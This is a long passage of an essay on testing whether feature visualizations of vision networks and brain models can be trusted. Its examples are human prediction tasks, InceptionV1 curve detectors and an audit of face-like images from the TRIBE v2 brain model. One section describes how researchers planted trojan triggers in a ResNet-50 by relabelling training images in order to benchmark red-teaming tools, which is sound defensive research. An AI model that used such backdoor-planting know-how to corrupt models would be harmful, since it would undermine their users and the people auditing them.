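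Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much elimination helps. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it, and kept the weakly activating ones. People still scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the 2023 comparison, the ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%, but its score was 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer's was 27 points above its own. The program's formula also rewards elimination, since half of it concerns the weakly activating query, so its rankings of networks may have the same bias.

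Photographs also beat synthetic images when Borowski and colleagues showed participants only one strongly activating reference image, so elimination is unlikely to explain the advantage.

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In the first, people click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active. The score compares the clicked spot with a heatmap of the feature, and 50 is chance. In the second, people describe the feature in words. The study collected 13,400 responses from 377 people on sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Features from ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, scored 86 on the clicking task. Features from four widely used general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80, and people agreed less in how they described them.

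These are the most informative recent results on how well people understand current vision models, but they don't settle whether synthetic images help. Every participant saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so we can't tell what the MACO picture contributed. Colin and colleagues also found no significant relation between a model's accuracy and how interpretable its features are, but they tested only six models and could easily have missed the negative relation that the program found across 835.

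People's confidence was a poor guide. They felt surest about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

### Running the test

1. **Choose the units at random.** Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units didn't dominate. Borowski and colleagues found that hand-picked channels scored only slightly higher than random ones, but they had just nine hand-picked channels.
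2. **Use raters who don't know the hypothesis.** In the covering experiment, two of the researchers also took the test and did better with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (69%). They had designed the experiment, so their scores are useful mainly as an estimate of the best possible performance.
3. **Include a condition with no references and one with photographs.** A third group should see pictures made for a different unit. If those help as much as the right ones, people are not learning about this unit from its picture.
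4. **Fix the difficulty in advance**, for example with queries from the 99th percentile, and preferably test more than one level.
5. **Fix the rules for excluding raters in advance too.** In the 2023 experiment, more than 40% of the responses failed the quality checks. If researchers choose such rules after seeing the answers, they can change the result.

The number of trials needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Suppose a group's true accuracy is 60%, and the researcher wants to rule out guessing, which would average 50%. Over n trials, scores from guessing have a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 trials. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard deviations above 50%, or 59.8%, and the group would score below it almost half the time. With 194 trials, the threshold falls to 57.0%, and the group would pass it about 80%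 of the time.

Comparing two groups takes far more trials. For the same 80% chance of telling 67% from 60%, a researcher needs about 740 trials per group. Zimmermann and colleagues had 900 per group in the covering experiment, enough to show that references help. But detecting a 2-point difference between synthetic images and photographs would have taken about 8,500 per group, so either could still have a small advantage.

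These figures apply only if the trials are independent. They usually aren't, because some units are easier than others, so answers about the same unit tend to be right or wrong together. If 20 people judge each unit and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 194 to about 563. Adding units therefore usually helps more than adding answers per unit. In a pilot with 80 neurons, Colin and colleagues also found that adding units steadied a model's average more than adding trials did.

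### What the test misses

People can predict a unit well from the wrong cue. If a unit responds to branches but most of its top photographs show birds on them, someone who looks for birds will be right nearly every time, and the high score will seem to confirm that the unit detects birds. Catching the mistake requires test images that show one without the other, such as a bare branch and a bird in flight.

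An accurate picture can also fail this test. A unit may respond to a pattern that people can't easily see or name, and a faithful picture of it might look like coloured static. A score of 50% would then mean that the picture doesn't explain the unit to people, but not that it is inaccurate. Anyone who adjusted the method until people scored higher might replace the true pattern with something familiar. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who optimize networks for their program's score could end up with networks that score well but that people still don't understand.

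Testing synthetic images and photographs on the same units helps show whether the pictures or the units are hard to understand. For one channel tested by Borowski and colleagues, only four of ten people answered correctly with synthetic references, but nine did with photographs. For another channel, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers is a small sample, but these results suggest that the pictures, rather than the channels, were hard to understand. If people do poorly with both kinds of reference, the unit may respond to several unrelated things or to one thing they don't recognize, and their answers alone can't show which.

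## Check the method where the answer is known, and the finding by other means

When people learn nothing about a unit from its picture, researchers can check whether the method is at fault by trying it on a case where they know the answer, such as a feature they planted in the training data. Nobody knows the answer for features a network learns by itself, so confidence in findings about them has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the picture.

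### Artificial lesions in brain scans

In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) took 136,080 slices from MRI scans of 1,854 people and drew artificial lesions on about half of the slices. They made one version of the data with round, soft-edged lesions and another with square, sharp-edged ones. For each version, they trained a small network with five convolutional layers to tell altered slices from unaltered ones, and it did so with over 99% accuracy. A third network learned to tell men's scans from women's with 92% accuracy.

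They then made pictures for channels in all three networks. By the third layer, pictures for the square-lesion network contained rectangles, most of them nearly square, and one for the round-lesion network looked like a honeycomb. The two networks had the same design and almost the same training images, so neither the architecture nor the smoothing explains why one gave squares and the other circles.

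Eitel and colleagues describe this match but don't score it, and they printed a selection from many regularizer settings. The match would be easy to score by asking someone who doesn't know which network each picture came from to sort ten pictures into "square" and "round". Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

The pictures for the sex classifier were blurry and hard to interpret. Eitel and colleagues suspect that this network needed more data. It also worked on whole three-dimensional scans, so it differs from the lesion networks in several ways. The differences between men's and women's brains may also have no compact shape. The lesion result is good evidence that the method can recover a small shape with a definite outline, but not that it can show a diffuse difference. Eitel and colleagues propose a useful intermediate case, the hummingbird sign, a known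 pattern of midbrain shrinkage in one neurological disease.

### Twelve planted features

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark that gives a score. They planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden association that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image. To plant them, they relabelled a small share of the training images that contained a trigger, such as 1 in 3,000, and trained the network for two more passes through the data.

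| Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers tested nine methods of synthesizing images, two of them new. For each trojan, a method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that best met its objective. A different group of 100 people viewed each method's images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time on average, but with 100 people, a useless method could easily score from 6% to 19% on one trojan.

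No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. Three of the four best methods search for image patches that fool the network. The fourth is ordinary feature visualization of the class unit, using a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Visualizing the same unit with the same objective, but in a Fourier basis, was among the worst methods. A poor result may therefore be due to how the optimizer represents the image.

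Pictures of inner units that raise the class score helped less than pictures of the class unit. Casper and colleagues think this is because several units together detect a trigger, and each unit also responds to irrelevant things. None of the methods revealed the style triggers. People who saw all the images did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

### Why natural features may be harder to find

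Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than faults that a network picks up by itself. They also chose triggers that most people would recognize, whereas a natural feature may have no everyday name. The test also provides two advantages that someone looking for unknown faults lacks. The methods start from the class that the trojan affects, and people choose from a list that includes the answer.

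Failure on the benchmark may not carry over either. A picture for the class "cicada" should look like a cicada, because the class unit responds mostly to cicadas. The fork produced the answer "cicada" in only 31% of images, so the image with the highest cicada score need not contain a fork. If it doesn't, a picture that correctly shows what most activates the unit would not help find the trojan.

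The benchmark is most useful for deciding how seriously to take a null result. If a method often misses a strong, recognizable feature in a known class, its failure to find a weaker one is hardly evidence that the network lacks it.

### Evidence for the curve detectors

InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) was trained only to name objects, but ten channels in its mixed3b layer came to respond to curves, each at a different angle, without anyone designing them to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these channels really detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) presents most of the experiments.

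**Visualizations.** Optimizing an image for any of the ten channels gives a curve. Adding a diversity term still gives only curves, though it would probably have revealed a second kind of stimulus that activated the channel about as strongly. The pictures also contain fine lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. This "combing" very probably comes from the network, though it could easily be mistaken for an artifact of the optimizer. It appears in pictures from many networks, and some of the units that the network builds its curve detectors from respond to lines sticking out from an edge. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible reasons for the combing and favour none.

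**Dataset examples.** Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand for channel 379 without seeing their activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each activation band. Images that strongly activated the channel reliably contained curves at the expected angle. The most negative values, which the network then sets to zero, came from curves at very different angles.

The weak activations are less clear and far more common. Cammarata and colleagues estimated each band's share of the channel's total output by multiplying its activation by its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, partly because another technique showed subtle curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. That technique is itself a kind of feature visualization, applied to the units in the layer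 below, so it could add curves that the photographs don't contain.

**Synthetic curves.** The researchers also drew curves by computer and varied their angle and radius. Some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour made little difference. Sharp corners gave weaker activations, which rose as the researchers rounded the corners into curves. One weakness was that barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

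A tuning curve is a graph of a unit's activation against one property of the input, here the angle. The researchers rotated photographs that activated one channel and recorded the activation of every channel in the family. As one channel's activation fell, its neighbour's rose. The channels cover most angles, with two large gaps and some smaller ones.

The weights that connect an early curve detector to a later one form a 5 × 5 grid. If the two detectors respond to similar angles, the large positive weights lie along a curve in the grid. The later detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces arranged along a longer curve. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights, and the pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next. There are also many smaller weights that the researchers don't understand.

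**Downstream use.** Units in the next layer for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors much as one would expect. Removing a unit is a stronger test of its use. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that when a detector of right-facing animal heads and necks was removed, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues used their account of how curve detection works to write a program that sets the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The resulting artificial detectors responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, over a range of angles and radii. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, says that putting the artificial detectors into the network in place of the trained ones mostly recovered its original performance, but gives no figure.

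### Which of these could fail together

The hand-sorted images and the rotated ones both come from ImageNet, so both could miss a response to something rare there. If one in every 1,000 images that activate a channel did so for some other reason, a random sample of 800 would contain none of them about 45% of the time. The drawings contain only curves, lines and corners, so they can't reveal a response to anything else. The comparison between the hand-built and trained detectors used similar drawings, so it has the same limitation.

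The evidence from the weights is not fully independent of the visualizations, even though reading weights involves no images. A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the units at both ends do, and Olah describes using feature visualizations as names for units. If the pictures were wrong about the layer below, the researchers would misread the weights as well. The hand-built detectors offer some protection, because ones based on a mistaken account would probably not have responded correctly to drawn curves.

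The pictures and the drawn curves are unlikely to both be misleading, because an optimizer's bias can put a curve into a picture but can't make a separately drawn curve activate the channel so strongly. Together they are very good evidence that curves activate these channels, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. Olah and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out a rare second stimulus.

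Channel 406 in the next layer shows why more than one kind of evidence is needed. It looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds at two other orientations. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Someone who tested it only with drawn curves could easily have misclassified it.

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* also provides evidence from a different network, AlexNet. When shown 362 shapes from earlier brain research, some of the network's units had shape preferences like those of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex.

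All seven arguments concern individual channels, and later work suggests these may not be the best units to study. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and tested its features with drawn curves. Some features matched the known detectors, and others filled gaps between their angles. One channel that responds to curves at two very different angles split mainly into three features, one for each angle and one for both. When Gorton strengthened the penalty that keeps few features active, the combined feature weakened and the separate ones grew stronger. The combined feature may therefore be an error of the autoencoder.

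In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, looked for groups of directions instead of single ones and concluded that the known curve detectors all read from one continuous range of activation patterns for curves. This doesn't contradict the finding that the channels respond to curves. But the idea of a family of separate detectors now looks partly like a product of studying channels one at a time, and the gaps in the tuning curves were an early hint of this.

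Every test can also fail at once for a simpler reason, if the copy of the network being tested differs from the original. Gorton found that a visualization library's copy of InceptionV1 had small differences in one layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour. It is worth comparing a copy's activations with the original's on a few images before testing it.

### Showing the pictures to animals and people

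An optimized image for a network unit usually activates it strongly, because the optimizer works on the unit itself. With a brain cell, researchers often have to optimize the image for a model of the cell instead. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes this procedure, called a closed-loop experiment:

1. Show an animal natural images and record how its neurons respond.
2. Train a model to predict the responses.
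3. Optimize an image for which the model predicts strong firing.
4. Show the image to the animal and measure the real response.

The optimizer can exploit the model's errors, so the real neuron may not respond to the picture as predicted.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tested such predictions in V4. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes their data from three macaques. The natural images were 640 grey pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. The researchers modelled each recording site using AlexNet's activations. The optimized images typically produced a response about 40% higher than the site's highest response to a natural image. The researchers also tried to activate one site while keeping others quiet, with good but incomplete success.

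Walker and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the primary visual cortex of mice in *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models* (2019). The optimized images excited neurons significantly more than control images did. They were also more complex than the striped patches that many researchers considered ideal for these neurons, so the method didn't simply return what people expected.

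*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a later mouse experiment with an especially good control. The experiment used several different images synthesized so that they should all excite the same neuron. The controls were random alterations of the neuron's best image. Pixel by pixel, they were closer to that image than the other synthesized images were, but they produced only 55% as much activity. The neurons were responding to particular patterns, which could not have been detected by measuring pixel similarity.

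Ponce and colleagues, in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), evolved images using recordings from real neurons, without a model of the neuron. An image generator made pictures, a macaque looked at them, and a genetic algorithm used the generator's codes for the pictures that drove the neuron most to produce the next batch. The evolved images drove neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. This is a weaker test than those in the other experiments, because the search had selected images for high firing. But a natural image's similarity to the evolved image also helped predict how the neuron responded to that natural image, which the selection didn't guarantee.

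In experiments like this, firing may also change because the animal becomes less attentive or the recording gets worse. When Wang and Ponce compared their two generators, they randomly mixed the images from the two searches so that such changes would affect both searches.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the method to the human brain. They used 21 layers of Inception V3 to predict fMRI responses to two hours of film clips, then optimized images for five brain regions. The images for a face-selective region contained parts of faces, and those for a scene-selective region looked like places.

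In both people whose results are reported separately, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and one region for the other. If the images had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, four or more would pass the 5% threshold in only about one in 1,000 experiments. Images based on four people's data also worked on a separate group of four, with significant differences in three regions.

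These comparisons don't show whether the images work better than photographs of faces or places. Shinkle and Lescroart also subtracted the average preferences of the five regions before optimizing. An image therefore shows what distinguishes its region from the other four, which may not be what activates the region most.

A successful prediction also doesn't show which part of the picture matters. The bird in Wang and Ponce's BigGAN image did activate the site, but probably because of the curve of its neck. The same caution applies to *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images*, which also uses BigGAN. It first generates 100 images for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes and chooses the best classes for the brain region. Removing parts of the image and measuring again would show more clearly what the region responds to. Pictures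 from Bladon and Bent's brain model need the same test.

### Where to start when time is short

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, though they say they understood the basics at first glance. Few pictures justify that much work, so it makes sense to start with checks that take little work and could overturn the claim.

1. Look at photographs from the whole range of activations. This takes minutes if the activations are already stored, and it would expose a mistake like the one about cups and pans.
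2. Draw or edit images that contain the claimed structure, along with near misses such as corners for a curve detector, and measure the activations. This needs no optimizer, so it shares few errors with the picture.
3. Remake the picture with other seeds, regularizers and priors, which takes a few hours of computing per unit.
4. Run the method on scrambled networks. This costs more, but one set of networks can serve for many units.
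5. Test whether the picture helps people predict the unit, if they are going to use it for that.
6. Read the weights and try to rebuild the unit by hand only when a great deal depends on the finding.

Planting a known feature should come first if the method is new or if the claim is that a network lacks something. Photographs and drawings can test a structure already seen in a visualization, but they can't measure how often the method misses one.

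## A worked example: face-like images from a model of the brain

Bladon and Bent's pictures from a model of the human brain are a good test case for these checks. Some look like faces, and the researchers give enough numbers for an outsider to audit the results and disclose many of the weaknesses themselves. They conclude that feature visualization, applied to a model that learned only to predict brain scans, can recover what neuroscientists already knew about several regions of the visual cortex.

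### How they made the pictures

The pictures come from two connected networks. V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, turns a clip into activations. Meta's TRIBE v2 uses these to predict the fMRI signal at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRIBE v2 was trained on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people who watched videos or listened to stories.

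Bladon and Bent left both networks unchanged and optimized a still image, which they repeated to make a 64-frame clip. They did this for seven regions. V1 to V4 are successive stages of visual processing, with preferences that run from small edges to curves and fragments of shape. MT responds to motion, the fusiform face area (FFA) to faces and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) to places. For each region, the optimizer made this loss as small as possible:

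L = −(average response in the target region) + β × (average response in the rest of the cortex) + λ‖S‖²

S is the set of waves that make up the image, β is 1 and λ is 0.001. The second term is there because predictions for nearby regions rise and fall together, so maximizing the prediction for one region alone tended to raise the predictions for many. The waves were drawn on a 64 × 64 greyscale grid, which the program enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. The program ran five restarts of 3,000 steps for each region.

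The V1 images are dense fields of small edges and swirls, and the V4 images have curves two to three times as large. The MT images have streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The FFA images have eyes, noses and mouths in varying arrangements, and the PPA images have parallel lines.

### Evidence in favour

All seven regions had the same settings and the same five random seeds, so neither the smoothing nor the starting noise can explain why one region produces faces and another produces streaks. Each region's theme was also stable across restarts.

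The streaks are better evidence than the faces in one respect. Bladon and Bent report tuning experiments only for FFA, so they may have chosen settings that happen to produce good faces. They report no such tuning for MT, and the optimizer could not add real motion to a still image.

Other researchers have tested the same model without optimizing any images. d'Ascoli and colleagues showed it ordinary photographs, and its predicted responses to faces and places were strongest in roughly the same regions as in real scans. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, compared the model's responses to moving and still dots. Of the 1% of points that most preferred motion, 22% lay in MT and a neighbouring motion area, which together cover 0.42% of the cortex. Strawa wrote down the hypotheses in advance and first tried the analysis on stand-in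 models, one with known maps planted in it and one without. The result confirms that the model's MT region prefers motion, but not that streaks in a still image represent motion.

Bladon and Bent expected the PPA images to show scenes. They got lines instead and did not call them scenes or architecture, which makes their other descriptions more believable. But the model's PPA does respond to photographs of places, so the method apparently failed to show a preference that was there. Straight lines may be part of what the region responds to in those photographs, which would be easy to test by blurring or bending the lines.

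### The cross-region table

Bladon and Bent also measured how strongly each region's best image activated all seven regions. The units are roughly standard deviations of the fMRI signal, with zero as the average. Each column is for one image except the last, which averages their figures for five images of random noise.

| Response in | V1 image | V2 image | V3 image | V4 image | MT image | FFA image | PPA image | Noise |
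|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.123 | 0.059 | −0.076 | −0.084 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
| V2 | 0.123 | 0.138 | 0.127 | 0.053 | −0.045 | −0.047 | 0.027 | −0.005 |
| V3 | 0.086 | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.036 | −0.004 |
| V4 | 0.087 | 0.126 | 0.251 | 0.292 | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.044 |
| MT | −0.448 | −0.320 | 0.000 | −0.015 | 0.490 | 0.189 | −0.299 | −0.210 |
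| FFA | −0.102 | −0.029 | 0.123 | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.339 | −0.125 | −0.020 |
| PPA | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.068 | −0.147 | 0.266 | 0.029 |

They write that every image except V3's activates its own target most, but V2's image is also an exception. It activates V1 more than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and it activates V1 slightly more than V1's own image does. So five of the seven images activate their own target most, and the images for V1 and V2 hardly distinguish the two regions.

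High values on the diagonal are weak evidence. The loss rewards a high response in the target and a low one elsewhere, so an optimizer would probably produce much the same diagonal for seven arbitrary patches of cortex. The comparison with noise is also weak, because almost any successful optimization beats noise. It also compares the best of five restarts with the average of five noise images, when it should compare best with best or average with average.

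The off-diagonal values are more informative. The FFA image lowers PPA to −0.147, and the PPA image lowers FFA to −0.125. PPA has 194 points, about 1% of the cortex outside FFA, so the loss gave it very little weight in particular. The opposition between faces and places therefore probably comes from the model.

### How high is 0.339?

The FFA image reached 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a line drawing. Bladon and Bent call it a super-stimulus, but they tested only that one photograph and one drawing.

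*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) reports that when TRIBE v2 processed an ordinary colour video with sound, the middle 95% of its outputs ran from about −0.35 to 0.54, with an average of 0.07. The optimized image's value of 0.339 is inside that range, and the photograph's is close to the average. The range probably describes single points, and an average over the 104 points of FFA varies less, so 0.339 may still be unusual for that region. But the photograph seems to have been a weak reference. Running the model on a few hundred photographs and video clips of faces would show how high its FFA output normally goes.

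The photograph may have scored low partly because it doesn't move. Bladon and Bent describe repeated still frames as mildly different from the model's training data, but *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), by several of the model's developers, calls them "significantly out-of-distribution". Still images can be useful input, though. When Nasirzadeh Orang and While gave the model still pictures of charts, its output matched the direction of 11 of 14 differences that an earlier study had found in real brains. If the 14 differences were independent, guessing would match at least 11 about 3% of the time.

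### Is a coarse grey grid a prior?

Bladon and Bent describe their method as "prior-free", meaning it uses no image generator. This is an important strength, because nothing in the method has learned what a face looks like. But the grid is a strong constraint. It leaves 4,096 numbers to adjust, compared with 196,608 in a full-size colour image, and it can't represent any wave shorter than eight pixels. Bladon and Bent chose the grid because, in their words, "restricting the parameter space stops the optimizer from cheating".

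With colour allowed, the FFA image reached 0.343, almost the same as in grey. A face is still recognizable under a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture. Bladon and Bent consider the grey score a more faithful measure of the response to the face itself. They may be right, but the two scores can't show how much the texture contributes. Filtering the texture out of the colour image and measuring the response again would show this.

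The starting resolution mattered too. Bladon and Bent divide FFA's response by the average response of the other regions, and this ratio rose from 3.59 to 13.33 when they began with a coarse image and added detail later. The ratio is a poor measure because that average can be close to zero. For the FFA image in the table, the other six regions average 0.006, which gives a ratio of about 55. If PPA's response had been just 0.04 lower, the ratio would have been a large negative number. Subtracting the average instead of dividing by it avoids this problem. In greyscale, starting with a coarse image was not obviously better, so it's unclear how much selectivity improved.

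The grid is therefore a prior in the broad sense. It favours large, soft shapes, in which people easily see faces, and it would hide any preference for fine detail in V1. It can't explain the differences between regions, because the runs for every region used it. A researcher could test whether the grid helps produce the faces by repeating the FFA runs with MACO, or with ordinary pixels and random shifts.

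### Choosing which face to show

The main figure has 35 panels, one for each restart of each region. In one FFA panel, Bladon and Bent replaced the restart's image with the clearest face their method had produced. They say so in the caption and explain that it was not the image with the highest activation. They also recommend choosing representative images by looking at them, since activation is a poor guide to how recognizable an image is.

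That advice is reasonable for illustrating a finding. Using the image as evidence is circular, because the researchers picked it for looking like a face and then reported that it looks like a face. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* calls this error circular analysis, or double dipping.

If 5% of runs produce a clear face by luck, a researcher who has made 50 runs while developing the method has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one. Bladon and Bent don't give the number of runs behind their clearest face, so readers can't do this calculation for it. They do write that facial features appeared in all five restarts, but readers can check only four in the figure.

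Hand-picking had a small effect in Borowski and colleagues' study, but that is little reassurance here, because choosing channels is a milder kind of selection than keeping the best of many images for one target. The cross-region table doesn't have this problem, because Bladon and Bent chose its images by activation. The simplest fix for the figure is to print the image from every restart and put the clearest face in a separate, labelled panel.

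People who expect faces also tend to find them. In *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019) told nine people that half of a set of images contained faces. All the images were noise, yet participants reported a face in 23.5% of them on average, and one person did so in 44%. The researchers suspect that some participants were only giving the expected answer. At the average rate, someone shown five noise images would report faces in all five less than once in 1,000 tries, so expectation alone is an unlikely explanation for the FFA images. But optimized images contain curves and dark spots, which an expectant viewer could mistake for parts of a face more easily than noise.

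### The missing controls

The easiest missing control to run is to change which points count as FFA. Picking 104 points at random would give a null model that is too easy to beat, because scattered points have little in common. A better method, suggested by Strawa's statistical test, is to rotate the map of regions around the surface of the brain so that each patch keeps its size and shape. If many of the rotated patches also give faces, then V-JEPA 2 produces faces readily, and the FFA image is weak evidence about FFA. If hardly any do, the face depends on what TRIBE v2 learned about that part of the cortex.

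Repeating the visualization with an untrained V-JEPA 2 would test whether the faces depend on learned visual features. They may not, since Baek and colleagues found face-like preferred images in untrained networks. Scrambling V-JEPA 2's weights and leaving TRIBE v2 unchanged would be quick, but the faces could disappear simply because TRIBE v2 was receiving activations unlike any it had learned from. A fair test would retrain TRIBE v2 on the scrambled network's activations. If faces still appeared, they would not be evidence that V-JEPA 2 had learned about faces. If they disappeared, that would show that its training was necessary, but the face might still not be specific to FFA. Retraining takes about a day on one GPU, but d'Ascoli and colleagues needed 128 GPUs for a day to compute the activations for all their data, and Bladon and Bent had a single consumer graphics card.

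Blind matching needs no computing. Someone who hasn't seen the study gets one image per region, chosen by a fixed rule, and a list of the seven regions with their known preferences, then pairs them up. A guesser has a 1 in 7 chance of placing any one image correctly and would get four or more right only about 2% of the time. If most people matched the FFA and MT images correctly and confused V1 with V2, the results would agree with the table. If they couldn't match the FFA image, its resemblance to a face would depend on knowing which region it came from.

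Cutting the FFA image into squares and shuffling them would test whether the model responds to a face or only to its parts. TRIBE v2 averages V-JEPA 2's activations over the whole image, so it has no direct information about where anything is. If shuffling hardly lowers the response, "eyes and noses" is a better description of what the model responds to than "a face". The averaging also limits what the V1 to V4 images can show. In a real V1, each point responds to one small part of the visual field, but Strawa found no such map in the model. The progression from small edges to larger curves may be real, but the model lacks much of the organization of these regions.

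Finally, only scans of people can show whether the images affect brains as TRIBE v2 predicts. Shinkle and Lescroart ran this kind of test with images from another model. If the FFA image raised activity in real FFAs more than photographs of faces and the images made for other regions did, TRIBE v2's prediction would hold outside the model. If it didn't, the image might still represent TRIBE v2 accurately. Bladon and Bent list this test as future work and accept that claims about the cortex depend on it.

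TRIBE v2's FFA region very likely responds to faces, but the photographs are better evidence for this than the optimized images.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The structure survives changes of method | Faces in grey and in colour, both on the same coarse grid | Partly met |
| Nothing appears on a blank | Noise images, but no untrained network or rotated regions | Not tested |
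| An independent method agrees | Photographs of faces activate FFA; moving dots activate MT | Met for faces; partly met for motion |
| The method recovers known answers | Faces for FFA and streaks for MT, but lines for PPA | Partly met, without blind raters |
| Predictions hold in new tests | No scans of people | Not tested |
| Each image is specific to its region | Target highest for five images of seven, which the loss encourages | Weakly met |
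| The response is compared with natural images | One photograph and one drawing | Too few to judge |
| A fixed rule selects the images | Activation for the table; appearance for one FFA panel, as disclosed | Met for the table, not for that panel |

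## Decide what safety claim a visualization can support

A mistake about Bladon and Bent's face-like images would do little harm. A mistake would do more harm when a company uses evidence from inside an AI system to argue that the system is safe to release. People judging such an argument need to know which conclusions a picture supports, and whether pictures make conclusions seem better supported than they are.

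### Do pictures make claims more convincing?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from a study of brain images. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies, each with a conclusion that didn't follow from its data. One claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. They agreed slightly more that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article had a brain image.

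In a second experiment, brain images did better than coloured maps of brain activity that looked about as complex, though the difference would not be significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans. Those who saw a brain image agreed more with the conclusion that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector.

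The third experiment had the largest effect, so Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated it ten times with 1,971 people. Across their data and the original data combined, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original. They also repeated another well-known experiment five times and found a clearer effect from adding neuroscience language to bad explanations, which raised people's satisfaction with them by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The brain image may have added little because the article already contained such language.

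Studies of AI explanations also suggest that extra material can raise trust without justifying it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. One group saw a candidate's profile, the prediction and a little about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The additions were correct but irrelevant to whether the model was fair. For example, the model's accuracy was 93.7%, which is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone will pass. The third group agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others.

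In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people reported more trust when a visualization came with a language model's written explanation than when they saw the visualization alone. But relevant information can also lower trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five explanation tools on biased models and found that the better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias.

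These studies are weak evidence that a striking feature visualization makes people overconfident. The effect of brain images nearly vanished in the replications. Correll and colleagues had fewer than 30 people per group and varied the amount of information, not the presence of a picture. None of the studies used feature visualizations. The better reason for caution is that people can draw a wrong conclusion from a picture even if pictures aren't especially persuasive.

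### Faults that nobody suspects

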